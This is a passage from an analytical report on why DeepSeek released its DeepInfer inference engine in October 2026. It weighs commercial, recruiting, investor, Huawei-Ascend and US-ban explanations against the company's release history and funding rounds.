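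$60,000 / 7,300 ≈ $8.20 per hour

At $38 it would take about nine weeks, before running costs. The two figures agree if customers pay for only about a fifth of the capacity that the $38 figure assumes. Otherwise DeepSeek was earning far more than the "reasonable profit" Liang had described. Prices and models changed between May and October, so he may have been right at the time.

#### Helping rivals

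Liang said he hoped others would deploy DeepSeek's models, but he was concerned that they would get details wrong, making the models perform worse or cost more to run. He was also willing to help competitors, and named Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot.

The later releases fit these statements quite well. deepseek-recipe deals with the kind of detail he worried about. DeepSpec can train drafters for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and outside developers used its recipe for Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepInfer helps rivals less directly, because they would have to rewrite parts of it for their own models.

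### October 2026: cost, energy and access

DeepSeek's announcement of DeepInfer focused on public benefits. According to 杨, the company wanted to share its deployment experience so that developers and businesses could improve the speed and throughput of large-scale inference on their own machines and in public clouds. This would lower computing costs, save energy and bring AI to more people. Global Times quotes DeepSeek's hope for "more equitable, transparent, and trustworthy" AI services that everyone can afford.

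Liang was already aiming for cheap access in 2023. In the reported announcement, DeepSeek gave energy as a new reason for publishing code and no longer mentioned talent or its debt to other projects.

DeepInfer can lower costs for companies that process large batches of documents and for engine developers who copy its methods. It helps the public cloud services DeepSeek mentioned much less, because DeepSeek still has not open-sourced the cache system, which could save them the most money.

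Better software can save electricity. The gains SemiAnalysis measured for V4-Pro on B200 chips mean almost 40% less electricity per token, but those gains came from the public engines. The reports of DeepSeek's announcement give no comparable figure for DeepInfer.

Total consumption may still rise. Wu argues that companies respond to lower prices by running more agents for longer. But Liang told investors that even doubling the price would barely change how many tokens DeepSeek's customers used. If he was right, greater efficiency would reduce DeepSeek's electricity use, at least in the short run.

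Liang's view of demand weakens the argument about access, because if customers hardly react when a price doubles, the price isn't keeping them away. DeepSeek's pricing was also less generous than its statements suggested. Its prices are still low, but the August 2026 increase more than doubled the off-peak price of V4-Flash output, and V4.1-Flash launched only slightly below the new price.

DeepInfer mostly widens access indirectly. Few organizations have enough GPUs to run it efficiently, but far more people can benefit if vLLM and SGLang adopt the useful parts of its code, which the license allows.

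### DeepSeek's answer about the missing parts

DeepSeek attributes the gaps in DeepInfer to code that is too closely tied to its internal infrastructure, one of the three reasons it gave in April 2025 for withholding the whole engine. It no longer cites the other two, heavy customization and a lack of staff to maintain a public project. Releasing an engine that supports only its own model avoids most of both problems.

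DeepInfer's scope supports the explanation. The release stops roughly where an engine would need to exchange information with the cluster's management software, which outsiders don't have.

But engineers can remove coupling. DeepSeek removed enough of it to publish an engine eighteen months after calling such a release impractical, and it had already made 3FS, another internal system, installable by outsiders. It hasn't said how much work it would take to release the cache manager. A simplified version that runs on 3FS without the cluster software would be enough for many operators, and projects such as LMCache and Mooncake already show that a cache system can work outside the company that built it.

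## Commercial and political explanations, and how well they fit

In its stated reasons, DeepSeek says little about the profit it may have given up. The day after DeepInfer came out, a columnist for 凤凰网科技 argued that DeepSeek could have kept cheap serving as its own advantage. Competitors with the same weights would have needed engineers and machine time to learn to serve them as cheaply, and that lead could have protected DeepSeek's profits for a while. The columnist concluded that DeepSeek didn't seem interested in keeping that advantage.

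Other explanations hold that DeepSeek benefits commercially or politically from publishing its infrastructure. No outsider has produced internal documents about the decision, so what follows about motives is inference. But each explanation has implications for which parts DeepSeek would publish and when, so it can be tested against the company's releases since 2025.

| If DeepSeek wanted | It should have published | And at this time |
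|---|---|---|
| Wider use of its models | What other hosts most need to serve customers | On the day each model came out |
| Free maintenance | Parts that many other projects use | Early, while the code was still changing |
| Recruits | New technical work, with engineers' names on it | Soon after each advance |
| Investors | Evidence of low costs | Around a funding round |
| To show that its scale protects it | Everything, including the cache manager | Once the service was large |
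| To support Huawei | Ascend code as good as its Nvidia code | No later than the Nvidia code |
| To reach users despite government bans | A complete server that small organizations can run | After new restrictions |

### Making the complement cheap

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In a 2002 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible.

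Suppose three customers would pay up to $100, $80 and $65 a day for a working AI system, which takes a chip and serving software. The chip costs its maker $20 a day to supply. If another company sells the software for $30, the chipmaker does best by charging $50. Two customers buy, and it earns

2 × ($50 − $20) = $60

If the chipmaker gives away equally good software, it can charge $65, sell to all three customers and earn

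3 × ($65 − $20) = $135

It should therefore be willing to spend up to $75 a day on writing free software.

Nvidia is in much the same position. It sells chips and publishes the source code of TensorRT-LLM, its inference engine, and Dynamo, which coordinates many serving machines. Better serving software makes each chip worth more to its buyer. Nvidia does not publish the source code of cuBLAS, its matrix library, which other chipmakers could adapt for their own products.

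DeepSeek's case is harder because it gives away the weights and earns its money by running them. Almost all its revenue comes from the API, while its chatbot app is free and carries no advertising, as 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. A free engine is a complement to the weights, but it also helps other hosts sell a substitute for the API. DeepSeek gains sales only if total use of its models grows faster than its own share shrinks:

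new total × new share > old total × old share

If DeepSeek sold 60 of every 100 tokens its models produced, and publication raised that total from 100 to 150, DeepSeek would need more than 40% of the larger market to sell more tokens than before.

A developer who builds a coding agent with V4.1-Flash at another host might later move to DeepSeek because cached input costs less there. The move is easier if the other host uses deepseek-recipe, because its deployment then handles requests the way DeepSeek's API does.

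DeepSeek may also have had few sales to lose. According to 张, who summarizes a report by The Information, the company devotes more than 70% of its computing power to training new models and less than 30% to inference. Liang told investors that higher revenue wasn't a priority. If serving more customers would take chips away from research, DeepSeek loses little when another host serves those customers. The higher peak prices DeepSeek introduced in August 2026 are consistent with a shortage of serving capacity, though the company may simply have found that customers would pay more.

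The timing counts against this as an explanation of DeepInfer. By early October, before DeepInfer's release, 31 providers offered V4.1-Flash. They needed an API server and a cache system more than another engine, and DeepInfer has neither. DeepSeek's work with vLLM and SGLang, which had V4 running on the day of the model's release, fits the explanation much better.

Revenue is also inconclusive. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that the September rate was more than double that of a few months earlier. But DeepSeek had raised its API prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5 in August, so revenue could have doubled without customers using any more tokens.

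### What other companies publish

| Company | Main product | Weights of its main models | Serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Not its main business | Engine and coordination software public |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Access to their own models | Private | Private |
| Moonshot | Access to its own models | Public | Cache system public |
| DeepSeek | Access to its own models | Public | Engine public, cache manager and request balancers private |

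OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain from publishing an engine. Outsiders can't download their main models, so a public engine would spread their methods without bringing those models to more users. The two companies may also have more to lose. 龙 quotes the technology commentator Teortaxes, who considers public benchmarks worthless next to what the leading labs run internally. Teortaxes offered no measurements, and the labs publish none that could be used to check the claim.

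Companies that only host other people's models have another reason for secrecy. 腾讯科技 describes businesses that train no frontier model and sell access to DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. They all start from the same weights, so much of the advantage one can have over another comes from lower serving costs. 腾讯科技 also warns that competition may lead companies to pass efficiency gains on to customers through lower prices. A host that published its improvements would speed that up.

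Moonshot is the most awkward comparison for DeepSeek because it also sells access to models whose weights are public, yet it published Mooncake, the system it developed to store and move cache for its Kimi service. DeepSeek has kept its own code for that layer private. Moonshot's choice shows that an API business can publish such a system, though DeepSeek's may be harder to separate from the rest of its cluster.

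The comparison suggests that public weights are a better explanation than an unusual attitude to serving software. Once a company has released a model's weights, other hosts will serve the model, and a better engine can at least improve its performance on those hosts.

### Outside engineers

In April 2025 DeepSeek said it was too small to maintain a large open-source engine. One could easily infer from this that publishing is a way to get engineering done without hiring, since companies with their own reasons to improve a library do part of the work.

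This happened with the February 2025 libraries. Tencent's engineers sped up DeepEP, and Nvidia wrote FlashMLA kernels for its next generation of chips. The choice of which parts to release also fits this explanation, since many projects can call a matrix library, while few could have used an engine full of changes for one company's models. But DeepSeek rewrote most of DeepEP in spring 2026, so some of the outside work on the first version was useful to DeepSeek for only about a year.

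DeepInfer is less likely to attract such help, because people improve the software they use and most hosts will stay with vLLM or SGLang. DeepSeek can already copy improvements from both without publishing anything in return.

A better version of the argument is that publishing the engine could save DeepSeek work when it copies improvements from vLLM. Suppose vLLM gains 100 useful improvements a year. Adapting each one might take an engineer two days if DeepSeek's code resembles vLLM's, and ten if it doesn't. The difference is 800 working days a year, or the work of three to four engineers, which is a lot for a small team. Publishing the engine lets vLLM's developers adopt DeepSeek's methods, which could keep the two designs more similar.

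Publishing the engine would have saved DeepSeek the most maintenance work in 2024, soon after it copied vLLM's code. DeepSeek waited until the two codebases had diverged for at least two and a half years, so saving maintenance work probably wasn't its main reason for publishing the engine when it did.

### Recruits and investors

Liang has said that publishing helps DeepSeek attract people, and the company's habit of naming the engineers behind its work supports this. The engine is an exception, because its engineers had to wait years before anyone outside the company could read their code, even though other engineers admire work on scheduling and memory management. DeepSeek has also raised a great deal of money, which now gives it another way to recruit.

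DeepSeek took its first outside funding in June 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). A much larger round followed in the autumn. The figures for the first round come from 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026), and those for the second from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

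| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | June 2026 | By 20 November 2026 |
| Amount | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan, according to earlier reports |
| Valuation | Nearly 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), including the new money |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion yuan), Tencent (10 billion), the battery maker CATL and related funds (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL-backed funds (about 9.6% of the investment vehicle each), China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity (about 7.7% each) |

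DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the size of the second round, but company records make the reported amount credible. The new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, and 17.3% of 615.5 billion yuan is about 106 billion.

A desire to attract investors can't explain the whole series of releases. Open-Source Week came sixteen months before DeepSeek's first outside funding round, when Liang had said he had no plans to raise money. DSpark came out less than two weeks after that round closed, too late to influence it.

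DeepInfer is the release whose timing fits a commercial explanation. In September, DeepSeek planned to complete its second funding round by the end of October. On 20 October it published the engine along with a figure of $38 per GPU-hour, which would interest potential investors. 龙 reports that Zephyr, the investment researcher who estimated DeepSeek's margins, described the disclosure as revealing the core secret recipe behind the company's business model.

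But DeepSeek could have published the figure without the code, or shown the figure to investors privately. The terms of the first round gave outside backers priority access to financial information, and several of them invested again.

The price investors paid gives only a rough indication. Without the new money, the final valuation was about

615.5 − 105.5 = 510 billion yuan

Reports in September put DeepSeek's valuation at 500 billion yuan. If that figure also excluded new money, investors valued the existing company only 2% higher after DeepInfer appeared. If it included the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek then hoped to raise, the increase was about 13%. Demand for the round was very strong, and nothing links the increase to the published code.

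The structure of the first funding round also makes it unlikely that investors pushed DeepSeek to publish. All outside backers except China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they received no voting rights in DeepSeek. Liang could therefore continue giving away code even if they preferred to keep it private. This may change if DeepSeek goes public. 金融界 reports that Citic Securities had begun examining the company to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, although the two had not signed a formal agreement in September.

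### An advantage that survives publication

腾讯科技 supports Liang's claim that rivals couldn't match DeepSeek's costs even if they knew everything, pointing to DeepSeek's hardware, its stored caches and the parts it withheld. On this account, DeepSeek gave up little by publishing the engine because rivals can't do much with it.

The August price increase is the best evidence. DeepSeek's weights were public, so other hosts could offer the same models, but Liang said customers didn't leave when prices rose. DeepSeek's API already had a reported gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, before the increase. That margin is based on reported sales, unlike the theoretical figures DeepSeek published itself. Liang's statement about customers is weaker evidence because he made it to investors during a fundraising round.

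Zephyr's "secret recipe" suggests the opposite. He argued that DeepSeek's speeds far exceed the published results of Nvidia, SGLang and vLLM. Publication gave rivals something valuable if much of that difference came from the engine, but much less if it came from the hardware and the volume of requests. Zephyr compared different systems under different conditions, so his figures don't show how much each contributed.

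Scale and stored caches also protect DeepSeek in different ways. An operator needs many simultaneous customers to keep a large group of experts busy, and it can't get them by downloading DeepSeek's releases. Caching depends much less on scale, because most of what a coding agent reuses comes from its own earlier requests. SemiAnalysis' AgentX results suggest that a small host that stores this text can reuse nearly as much of it as DeepSeek can. Such a host mainly needs storage and software to manage it, and DeepSeek withheld its management software.

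The unpublished cache manager is a problem for Liang's argument. If scale alone protects DeepSeek, publishing it should do the company little harm, but if the cache manager is an important advantage, DeepSeek stopped publishing at the point where openness would have started to harm its business.

The record fits a commercial motive for withholding the cache and DeepSeek's technical explanation equally well. Software that depends closely on a private cluster is hard to publish, and it may also be valuable. If DeepSeek removed that dependence for its own purposes, for example to run its service in someone else's data center, and still kept the code private, the commercial motive would fit better than the technical explanation.

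The argument from scale explains the timing better. DeepSeek kept the engine private in early 2025. When it published DeepInfer, a single cluster was handling 200 times as many tokens as its whole service had handled in early 2025.

### Ascend and Chinese policy

The Chinese government wants companies to depend less on American chips, and DeepSeek's Ascend code helps with that. The technology site 雷峰网 introduced the September toolkit as a joint effort with Huawei to break dependence on CUDA. The strongest version of this explanation is that a company that relies on Chinese chipmakers, investors and officials has good reasons to do what they welcome, even without an order from Beijing.

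State-linked investors now have a stake in DeepSeek. The national AI fund put about 980 million yuan into the first round, roughly 2% of the total, and invested on different terms from the other outside backers. State-owned China Mobile was among the largest contributors to the second round, and China Telecom also took part. DeepSeek released its Ascend toolkit on 30 September, while it was raising that money. Global Times, a state newspaper, gave Ascend and Nvidia equal prominence when it reported the release of DeepInfer.

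None of this shows that the state asked for the code. The national fund's investment was small, and Tencent and CATL, both private companies, contributed more to the second round than China Mobile did. DeepSeek also published its Nvidia libraries nineteen months before the Ascend versions, and DeepInfer's Nvidia version was more complete at release. This order would be strange if helping Huawei had been the main purpose from the start.

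DeepSeek has a simpler commercial reason to support Ascend. If outside engineers found a way to make its software 5% faster on the 160,000 Ascend chips it has reportedly ordered, the gain would be worth as much as another

160,000 × 0.05 = 8,000 chips

A larger group of Ascend programmers would also find errors in Huawei's compilers and libraries that DeepSeek would otherwise have to find alone. Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models are complements, so each company benefits when the other's product improves. DeepSeek also keeps Nvidia support in the same engine, so it can more easily use whichever chips it can get and has a stronger position when buying them.

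The performance figures of 1 December also look more like an engineering report than propaganda. DeepSeek reported that an Ascend card was less than half as fast as the rival card in both phases. If DeepSeek had mainly wanted to promote Huawei, it could have left out the comparison. The figures still help Huawei, because they show a large commercial service running on its chips.

The commercial and political explanations predict almost the same releases since September 2026, so the code can't show which motive mattered more. The predictions could differ later if Nvidia's best chips became freely available in China. A company guided by cost would then put most of its effort into those chips, unless Huawei's had caught up.

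### Running the models where governments ban the service

A government can stop its staff from using DeepSeek's app, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An organization that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send its documents to China. 杨 reports that DeepSeek intended DeepInfer for private deployment, among other uses. An entrepreneur who resells access to models told 腾讯科技 that companies concerned about data security had begun to install models on their own machines.

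This answers some government concerns better than others. By March 2025, New York, Tennessee and Virginia had taken steps against DeepSeek on government devices, according to The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025). Security and privacy were the main reasons. That July, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned that DeepSeek "almost certainly" collects and stores chat histories and details of users' devices. FDD's *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025) describes the warning and the ban on government devices that followed. A model that runs without a connection to DeepSeek can't send the company a chat history.

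US federal restrictions go further. The legislation database AGORA summarizes two sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. One restricts DeepSeek on intelligence systems, with exceptions for national security and research (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). The other covers AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*), so a model from either company would still be covered if it ran on an American server.

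The broadest measure became public on 19 October 2026, one day before DeepInfer. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It exempts national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions.

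The order also covers third-party products (EconoTimes, *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products*, 2026), so a contractor can't avoid it by running V4.1-Flash with vLLM in Virginia and selling the result to a covered agency under another name. The government may have trouble finding out, however, because third-party uses are hard to track, as *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes. The order doesn't apply to private computers or personal use, so American companies that don't sell to covered agencies can still self-host DeepSeek's models.

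Reports differ on the reasons for the order. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware. A BBC report summarized in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) states that the department did not specify the security threats. Published serving code would help with some of these concerns, since a security team can search it for hidden connections or harmful instructions. Inspecting the weights would help much less, because reading hundreds of billions of numbers doesn't reveal how a model will behave in every situation.

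DeepSeek published DeepInfer on 20 October, the same day the notice appeared in the Federal Register. This timing is less significant than it looks, because DeepSeek could not have prepared the release in a day. The order itself dates from 24 July. DeepSeek could have expected something like it, since SamSearch, a vendor's site, reported in August that the US government planned procurement limits and other restrictions on Chinese models. There is no evidence that such an expectation affected the release.

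DeepInfer is also poorly suited to organizations that want to avoid DeepSeek's service. A hospital or city government would need an API server and probably has far fewer than 128 suitable GPUs. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's smaller models run well on gaming graphics cards and can handle most everyday tasks, but DeepInfer doesn't support those cards. The open weights and public engines do far more than DeepInfer to keep DeepSeek's models available.

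#### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that American companies had made similar accusations for some time.

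DeepSeek released its Ascend toolkit 22 days after the advisory and DeepInfer 42 days after it. Both releases could be an effort to win back trust through openness, especially as DeepSeek referred to "transparent, and trustworthy" AI services in its October announcement. They may have earned DeepSeek some goodwill among engineers.

But serving code can't address the accusation, because it shows how a finished model runs and the dispute is about what DeepSeek used to train it. An auditor could read all of DeepInfer without learning whether V4.1-Flash had been trained on answers from another company's models. To address that, DeepSeek would have to disclose its training data or records of how it obtained that data, and its infrastructure releases contain neither. DeepSeek's plan to share parts of the engine also dates from April 2025, seventeen months before the advisory.
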